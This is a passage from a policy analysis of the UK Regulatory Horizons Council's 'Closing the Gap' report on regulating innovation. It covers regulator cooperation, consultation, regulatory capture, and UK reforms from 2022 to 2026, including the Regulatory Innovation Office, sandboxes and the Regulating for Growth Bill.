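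Sharing expertise makes sense for general questions, such as how to test a machine-learning system for errors. It helps less with judging whether a particular error would matter in a hospital or an aircraft, so each regulator would still need some staff who understood both the technology and the sector.

The Council makes a similar argument about horizon scanning. Regulators mostly scanned their own fields separately, although many innovations cross fields. They also cut back when a safety scare or a consumer problem needed attention. In Recommendation 10, the Council asks regulators to pool the work where appropriate, and asks departments and the Government Office for Science to share more of their own findings with regulators. The Council planned to contribute a "scan of scans", drawing together what others had already found.

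The report's model for pooling among regulators was the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom formed it in July 2020 because online platforms raised problems for all three, and the Financial Conduct Authority became a full member in April 2021. By 2022 the members had published a joint work plan, started a shared horizon-scanning programme and suggested ways to remove barriers to cooperation. The competition and data protection regulators had also issued a joint statement on how their two areas of law fit together.

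This was a reasonable start, but the Council could cite only plans and publications, not any decision that the forum had improved. The members were also large regulators with an interest in the same companies. The natural partners for a small regulator with an unusual field are less obvious.

Cooperation abroad had produced more definite results. Since 2003 American and Japanese regulators had worked with companies and academics on trials of heart and artery devices, so that one trial could count in both countries. The Council lists four devices that the two regulators had approved this way.

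### Training and culture

Under Recommendation 2, the new Institute of Regulation and the UK Regulators Network would develop training on innovation for regulatory staff, with help from academics and innovators. The Council wanted the training to be practical as well as theoretical, because it had found in its technology studies that how officials interpret rules matters at least as much as how the rules are worded.

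The Council was also concerned about attitudes. Drawing on the psychologist Carol Dweck, it contrasts a "fixed mindset", in which people value knowing the right answer, with a "growth mindset", in which they treat failure as a chance to learn. Experts whose status depends on the existing system may dismiss challenges to it. This is plausible, but the Council offers no evidence that regulators with a growth mindset make better decisions. One of its case studies is a review meeting held by its own team, in which the section for things that "went well" was the fullest. Its aviation example is better. The industry assumes people will make mistakes, investigates them without focusing on blame, and designs systems that stop errors from becoming disasters.

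Recommendation 12 concerns "co-creation", in which a regulator and outsiders define the problem together before looking for a solution. An ordinary consultation starts later, when the regulator already has a proposal. The Council asks regulators to share their experience of co-creation. It also wants the government to consider how officials developed a rule, including whether they involved anyone beyond established firms.

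### Whom regulators should hear

Established firms have the money, knowledge and motive to talk to their regulator, while a newcomer may not know that a regulator covers its product. Many innovators told the Council that their contact with regulators was inadequate. Regulators also tend to rely on campaign groups to represent the public, though these groups have interests of their own.

The timing of consultation makes this worse. By the time a regulator publishes a proposal, its staff have usually put a lot of work into it and dropped the alternatives. The Council wants regulators to involve people earlier. In Recommendation 5, it asks regulators to develop better consultation methods together, and asks parliamentary committees to hold them to account for how they consult.

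Mitochondrial donation is a good example. Faulty mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy, can cause serious inherited disease. The treatment uses healthy mitochondria from a donor so that a mother does not pass the disease on. In 2012, before Parliament changed the law to allow the treatment, the fertility regulator held workshops, focus groups and open meetings and ran a public survey. It found general support, provided the treatment was safe enough and regulated. In 2017 the UK became the first country to license the technique.

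The regulator asked people for their views early, used several methods to do so, and learned under what conditions they would accept the treatment. But the Council does not show how much this influenced Parliament, or whether support would have been as high without it.

A second case shows how the organisers of a dialogue can affect its result. In a government-sponsored dialogue on new nuclear technologies, participants became more willing to consider them as the discussions went on. Many had been surprised to learn that nuclear power is low-carbon, and this framing strongly influenced their views, as did conversations with specialists. Participants may well have reached a better-informed opinion, but a department that wants a particular answer could use the same method to get it.

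### Ethics and responsible innovation

Consultation cannot settle every question of value, so regulators still have to decide how safe is safe enough and whose interests come first when interests conflict. Recommendation 4 is that they consider publishing the ethical frameworks behind such decisions, so that firms can predict the decisions and critics can challenge them. The government's Data Ethics Framework is a possible model. Officials score a project from 0 to 5 on transparency, accountability and fairness, and a score of 3 or less suggests that they should check the project again.

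Recommendation 6 is that innovators should adopt a "responsible innovation" approach, for example by signing up to a British Standards Institution standard. Regulators would take this into account and could supervise firms that behave well more lightly. But a firm can sign up to a standard without changing much. The Council's case studies include a speech by Andrew Bailey, then head of the FCA, who recalled the belief before the financial crisis that firms would succeed if left to themselves. Regulators would need to check what a firm does before supervising it less.

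### Could closer contact lead to capture?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve an industry's interests instead of the public's. The Council worries mainly about capture by established firms, and it warns that interested parties could also capture a co-creation group. It pays less attention to capture by innovators and their investors.

Recommendation 7 asks regulators to consider setting up investor panels. Ofgem, Ofwat and Ofcom already had staff who dealt with investors, but these staff mostly explained decisions to the largest investors. A panel would advise the regulator while it was still deciding, and would include people who back disruptive technologies. Several regulators could share a panel.

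The Council supports this with a Canadian example that does not fit. The Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada was setting up a panel to speak for ordinary people who invest their savings, whom the regulator exists to protect. The Canadian panel is much closer to a consumer panel, whereas venture capitalists on a British panel would speak for the companies they own.

The Council's case study of shale gas shows the risk. Companies had to stop work if they caused a tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more, and two of them wanted a looser limit. The Council reports their complaints and one company's plan to plug its wells, but not the reasons for the limit or the views of people living nearby. Investors can explain what a rule costs them, but they are not well placed to judge whether its benefits justify that cost.

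Regulators still have reason to consult innovators and investors. Established firms already have access to regulators, so hearing from their challengers should make a regulator's information less one-sided. But both groups may want weaker consumer protection. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing an investor panel's advice and its members' financial interests, and by putting the same questions to its consumer panel. Sandboxes also need some separation of roles, because a case officer who has spent six months helping a firm may find it hard to judge whether it deserves permanent authorisation.

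### More work for the same staff

These recommendations would give regulators much more to do, and most of those the Council surveyed already found it hard to prioritise horizon scanning. The Council says that "the right conversations at the right time" could achieve a lot without large extra resources. For example, it had suggested that the aviation regulator talk to the Digital Markets Unit about possible competition problems with drones.

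That is convincing for a conversation between two regulators. It is less so for public dialogues, which the Council says are hard to design and need specialists, or for sandboxes, which need case officers. The Council also concedes that the bodies lending their experts might need more funding. Pooling should save money on horizon scanning, where regulators may be duplicating one another's work, but somebody still has to organise it. If regulators drop horizon scanning whenever something urgent comes up, they will probably drop early consultation and training too.

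The Council does not estimate what any of these measures would cost or say which a regulator should do first. On the evidence it gives, advice to innovators and shared horizon scanning look like the best starting points for a regulator with few staff.

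## What became of the ideas in UK policy, 2022 to 2026

### The missing reply

In his foreword to *Closing the Gap*, Kwarteng wrote that he looked forward to responding to the report. The government does not seem to have published a response, and the report's official page does not link to one. Ministers did answer at least seven of the Council's other reports. In 2021 Kwarteng's department sent letters on fusion (June), medical devices and genetic technologies (August), and drones (October). Ministers later replied on neurotechnology, space and engineering biology.

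Kwarteng's departure from the department in September 2022 cannot be the whole explanation, because Grant Shapps, who became Business Secretary that October, answered the later report on neurotechnology. The subject of "Closing the Gap" may have mattered more. In the letters of August 2021, Kwarteng could leave the detail to the departments responsible for health and the environment, but no department was so obviously responsible for a report about how every regulator works.

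It is also unclear whether the government met the report's only deadline, which was winter 2022 for the system of alternatives to legislation in Recommendation 8. When ministers cited the report a year later in discussing such alternatives, they mentioned neither the deadline nor the planned "Alternatives Team".

### AI and the McLean review, 2023

The first major policy to resemble the report was the March 2023 White Paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers decided against a new AI law or a single AI regulator. Existing regulators would apply five broad principles in their own fields, at first without a legal duty to do so, and would regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The government would monitor risks centrally, set up a sandbox and help regulators improve their skills. This fits the Council's advice, but most of these ideas were in circulation before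 June 2022, so the overlap alone is not evidence that the report influenced the White Paper.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, objected in July 2023 that existing regulators left gaps in their coverage of some uses of AI, such as recruitment. It also thought they needed more money and stronger powers. In February 2024 the government announced £10m to improve regulators' AI skills, which partly addressed the concern about money but not the gaps in coverage.

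The best evidence of direct influence dates from November 2023, when ministers replied to a review of emerging technology regulation by Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser. Their reply, *HM Government Response to Professor Dame Angela McLean's Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), cites *Closing the Gap* twice. Ministers agreed with the Council that regulation is not always the best way to make a technology safe, and that technical standards can help. They also recommended *Closing the Gap* to regulators as guidance on proportionality.

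The change closest to one of the Council's recommendations was in the new Better Regulation Framework, the rules that departments follow when they propose regulation. Officials had to assess how every new regulation would affect innovation, much as the Council had asked in Recommendation 3. But ministers did not credit the Council with this change, and the idea was older than its report.

McLean's review also covered the Council. Ministers accepted that they should answer its advice on time, and promised a substantive reply within three months of each report, or six if they explained the delay. *Closing the Gap* was seventeen months old by then. The promise seems to have had some effect. The Council published its engineering biology report in January 2025, and the UK government replied on 16 April, broadly supporting the recommendations.

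Ministers accepted eleven of McLean's twelve recommendations, though they committed themselves to less than that figure suggests:

- **Risk.** McLean wanted the government to state in advance how much risk it would accept in each sector. Ministers said they would "consider including" more clarity in their policy statements to regulators.
- **Skills.** They agreed only "in principle" to let regulators offer specialists better pay. More concretely, the UK Regulators Network was building a shared jobs board for its 14 members.
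- **Sandboxes.** They announced three, for engineering biology, space and the sharing of radio spectrum.
- **Money.** McLean wanted a more secure future for the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which pays regulators to try new methods. Ministers left any spending after 2024–25 to the next Spending Review.

The fund matters because the Council's recommendations would have given regulators a lot of extra work. It had already paid for aviation sandboxes on drones and air taxis, and for artificial patient data for research on Covid and heart disease. According to the Global Entrepreneurship Network's *Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO)*, the fund offered up to £10m in its first round, £3.7m in its second, £12m in its third and about £8.9m in its fourth, in 2025. Regulators therefore had some money for experiments but could not count on it from year to year.

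### Smarter Regulation and the Council's sequel

The McLean response was part of Smarter Regulation, a programme the government had launched in May 2023. The programme led to the UK government's White Paper *Smarter regulation* in May 2024. Ministers proposed creating a council of regulators, publishing data on how regulators carried out the Growth Duty, and reviewing how satisfied businesses were with regulators. The data and reviews might have shown whether practice was changing, which the Council's survey could not. Ministers also proposed "10 principles of smarter regulation", two years after the Council had argued that the country did not need another list. The government lost the general election that July.

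The Council had meanwhile started a sequel. In the *Closing the Gap Series Overview* (2024) it described its recommendations as "well received" but said that regulators needed more support. It announced three projects:

1. *The Role of Regulation in Supporting Scaling Up* was about firms that have outgrown a small trial. The Council argued that start-ups face disproportionate regulatory burdens despite Britain's strength in research, and that safety norms and access to data can help to create markets for them.
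2. *A Delicate Balance* dealt with when and how to intervene. It put more emphasis on collecting data about products already on the market.
3. *Culture of Innovation* was meant to help regulators adopt the "growth mindset" without losing their expertise.

The second project was relevant to deciding when to end a watching brief, which the 2022 report had left open. The Council asks in the overview who should collect the data, who should analyse it and who should then act. A regulator that answers these questions at the start is more likely to notice when it has waited long enough.

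### The Regulatory Innovation Office absorbs the Council

The new Labour government launched the Regulatory Innovation Office in October 2024, fulfilling a manifesto commitment. The Office was meant to speed up approvals and get regulators to work together, and ministers planned from the start for it to take over the Council's functions, according to ITPro's *Gov's new Regulatory Innovation Office promises to remove red tape*. The two merged in October 2025, according to the Council's page.

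Under its charter of February 2026, the Council is still an expert committee that works independently of government. But the Office's *About us* describes it as a committee that "supports the RIO's objectives", and those objectives differ in tone from the Council's own. The Office's chair wrote in *Regulatory Innovation Office: One Year On* (2025) that the Office wanted regulators to be "tech positive". The Council's members had not wanted to favour innovation for its own sake, and they may now find it harder to tell ministers that a technology needs stricter rules.

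In its first year the Office concentrated on drones, engineering biology, space and AI in healthcare. It dealt with more than 150 businesses and over 40 regulators (MLex's *UK Regulatory Innovation Office to announce expansion into new areas* (2025)). These figures do not show whether approvals became faster or better. One of its grants follows the logic of the Council's report, giving £800,000 to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, the Council's model for joint working, to build a prototype of a single digital library for innovators (SCL's *This Week's Techlaw round-up* (2025)). Ofgem's experience suggests that many firms need this sort of help more than they need a sandbox.

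In 2023 ministers made the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology responsible for overseeing the Council's accepted recommendations. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, according to Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to 'rewire government'*.

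### A target for paperwork

In March 2025 the Treasury promised in its Regulation Action Plan to cut the administrative cost of regulation to business by 25% before the end of the Parliament. Administrative costs are what firms spend on showing that they comply, for example by filling in forms and keeping records. McDougall (2025), then a business minister, told Parliament that these costs came to £22.4bn a year, so the target was to save £5.6bn a year. The £22.4bn is only a rough estimate, because officials worked it out "top-down" from existing surveys and wage data.

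By July 2026 the government had achieved net savings of £1.5bn a year and identified another £0.5bn, according to its *Technical annex administrative burden reduction*. Together these are a little over a third of the target. The government estimates that a similar exercise between 2005 and 2010 saved £5.7bn in today's money, so a cut the size of the target has a precedent. But it needed to repeat the exercise, which suggests that administrative burdens build up again after they are cut.

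The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, counted the Action Plan as the tenth attempt since 2005 to support growth by cutting the cost of regulation. In *DBT and HMT must improve support for regulators to kickstart economic growth*, it warned that new regulation could cost businesses more than they saved. It also found that the Treasury and the business department had not fully explained which risks they were willing to accept. McLean had asked for such an explanation in 2023. Regulators will struggle to take more risk with confidence if they do not know whether ministers will defend them when something goes wrong. In June 2026 the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, said the two departments lacked a "robust plan", according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026).

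The target has little to do with the Council's main concern, which was innovation that never happens. A ban on a new product creates almost no paperwork, because a firm that cannot sell the product has no forms to fill in. The government could therefore meet its target in full without removing any barriers to new technology. Departments are rewarded for shortening a form but not for reconsidering the rule behind it, which is the kind of perverse incentive the Council had warned about.

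### The Regulating for Growth Bill

The government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill in the King's Speech of May 2026. Its two main parts are a general power to create sandboxes and a stronger Growth Duty. Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) described the Bill as "proposed" on 25 November 2026, so neither part was yet law.

Under the sandbox power, ministers could temporarily change or suspend laws that prevent a trial. *Regulatory sandboxes: what businesses can expect* (2026), a government guide, describes the process. Officials identify the legal obstacle and the government legislates for a sandbox. Firms then apply, agree safeguards and test their products on real customers. If the results are good, ministers can ask Parliament to make the change permanent. In *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), HM Treasury expected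 the powers to be ready for use in 2027.

This goes well beyond the Council's idea of a sandbox, in which firms stayed within existing law. It is closer to the Italian and Korean schemes the Council described, with a clearer route from a successful trial to a lasting change in the rules. It might also help where several rules block a project at once, a problem Ofgem had found.

In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Carr (2026) supports the sandbox power and thinks it is overdue. Carr, who spent three years developing proposals for a more ambitious Regulators Bill, argues mainly that Parliament has too little time to keep the law up to date. For example, riding a private e-scooter on a public road was still illegal in June 2026, years after the transport department had proposed a Bill to deal with it. Carr hopes that the Bill will contain a sweeping "Henry VIII power", which lets ministers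 amend Acts of Parliament through secondary legislation. Parliament gives such legislation less scrutiny, which makes the power useful for innovators but risky for everyone else. A House of Lords committee had repeatedly criticised the broad powers in an earlier Bill on product safety.

To keep tests safe, the government says each sandbox will have a time limit, legal safeguards and official oversight, and regulators will be able to pause or stop a test. These precautions are sensible, but the guide gives little detail. For instance, it promises "clear responsibilities and protections" without saying who would compensate an injured customer. Stopping a trial also works best when the harm is small and reversible, but the government's proposed uses include medicines and self-steering ships, where a single failure could cause large and irreversible harm.

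The stronger Growth Duty is more controversial. Regulators would have to "actively support" growth alongside their core responsibilities, report on what they had done and take account of formal "steers" from ministers, according to the UK government's *Regulation action plan progress report* (2026). Ministers named Natural England, the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive among the regulators it would cover (City AM's *Ministers to be handed 'statutory powers' to steer regulator's growth agenda*).

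Carr expects this part of the Bill to do more harm than good. Regulators already must balance the Growth Duty against many other duties, some of which conflict with it. Officials who tried to count Natural England's duties gave up at 400. Former chief executives of Ofwat and Ofgem told Carr they had so many duties that they could justify almost any decision. Most regulators Carr knows already do what they can for growth, and could do more only with extra money or changes to their other duties.

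The government replies that the new duty will not undermine regulators' core objectives. If so, it may not change many decisions, since the hard cases are those in which growth and protection conflict. If it does change them, regulators could lose the public's trust, which the Council warned in 2021 could happen under an equal duty to promote innovation. That is a serious risk for a body like the Health and Safety Executive, whose approval helps a firm only if the public trusts it.

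Ministers also moved away from the Council's position on consultation. In September 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, told them that public consultations were not always necessary and that departments could find other ways to hear from the public and experts. He cited a rule on microchipping cats, which took nearly five years even though 99% of respondents to the first call for evidence supported it. The Council had also criticised late, formal consultations, but it wanted to replace them with earlier and broader ones. If departments drop the formal stage and add nothing, established firms that already have contacts among officials will gain the most.

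### AI in 2026

The King's Speech contained no Bill devoted to AI, as Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026 commercial technology and regulatory developments* (2026) noted. The main new proposal was the AI Growth Lab, a sandbox in which several regulators would jointly supervise trials of AI products that fall under more than one of them. The Lab is one of the intended uses of the Bill's sandbox power. It fits the Council's concern about technologies that fall between regulators. But because firms choose whether to enter a sandbox, it does little about those that release risky products without consulting a regulator.

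In September 2026 Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that the government's "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people. Ministers were studying whether existing institutions and rules were adequate and were keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. This is close to what the Council called a watching brief, and it has the same weakness, because Narayan did not say in the letter what evidence would lead the government to act. The Council's own test suggests that waiting is hardest to defend when a harm could be irreversible and is approaching quickly, and some risks from advanced AI may be like this.

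### Incentives and the return of the Better Regulation Executive

John Kingman, a former senior Treasury official, and Shriti Vadera, a former minister, offered a different diagnosis in *Taming Leviathan* (October 2026). They argue that Britain has too much regulation because of the incentives governments face. Ministers are under constant pressure to regulate, but the costs fall on businesses, consumers and public services and do not appear in any department's budget. Departments therefore keep adding rules with little thought for the total. The burden is heaviest on small firms. Kingman and Vadera cite survey figures in which the smallest firms spend about eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones.

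The incentives argument is a strong challenge to *Closing the Gap*. The Council recognised the pressure on regulators to act, but its remedies were mostly training, guidance and a change of culture. Officials trained in innovation will still get the blame for accidents and no credit for products that reach the market. The incentives argument also explains why regulators could sincerely accept the principles for two decades and not follow them. In a National Audit Office survey published in January 2026, 64% of regulators expected innovation to be the greatest determinant of economic growth, so lack of belief in it is probably not the main obstacle.

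Kingman and Vadera want the government to measure "policy costs", meaning the cost of doing what a rule requires, as well as the cost of paperwork, and to hold the total at or below its July 2024 level by offsetting each new burden with savings. Counting policy costs would deal with one defect of the 25% target, but a cap on costs leaves out benefits. A rule that costs £10m and prevents £100m of harm would use up as much of the allowance as a useless rule that costs the same. The Council had opposed "one in, x out" rules, which work similarly. Even the wider measure would probably not count the products that firms never launched.

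They also proposed a new Better Regulation Executive at the centre of government, with a chair from outside. In the same month, Healey used the Budget to restore the Executive, which had lapsed after the Council gave it a leading part in several recommendations. Because the two plans came so close together, they may reflect shared thinking rather than the influence of one on the other. In November the government named William Sargent, co-founder of the visual effects company Framestore, as chair until May 2028. Sargent had led the earlier Executive from 2005 to 2009. According to Business Quarter, the new one is a joint unit of the Treasury and the Prime Minister's office, and a group of senior ministers oversees it.

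That gives it more authority over departments than the Council had. But its main job is to deliver the 25% cut in administrative costs. The Council had wanted the old Executive to write guidance on lost innovation and help departments find alternatives to legislation.

Departments also still neglect post-implementation reviews, one of the basic practices the Council recommended. In *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, Gibson (2026) reported that 40 legally required reviews were overdue in November 2026, down from 47 in May. Gibson chairs the Regulatory Policy Committee, which had complained about the backlog for years, and departments' most senior officials had promised to clear it. The backlog supports the view of the regulators who told the Council they preferred automatic expiry, since even a legal duty to review has not been enough to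 get the reviews done.
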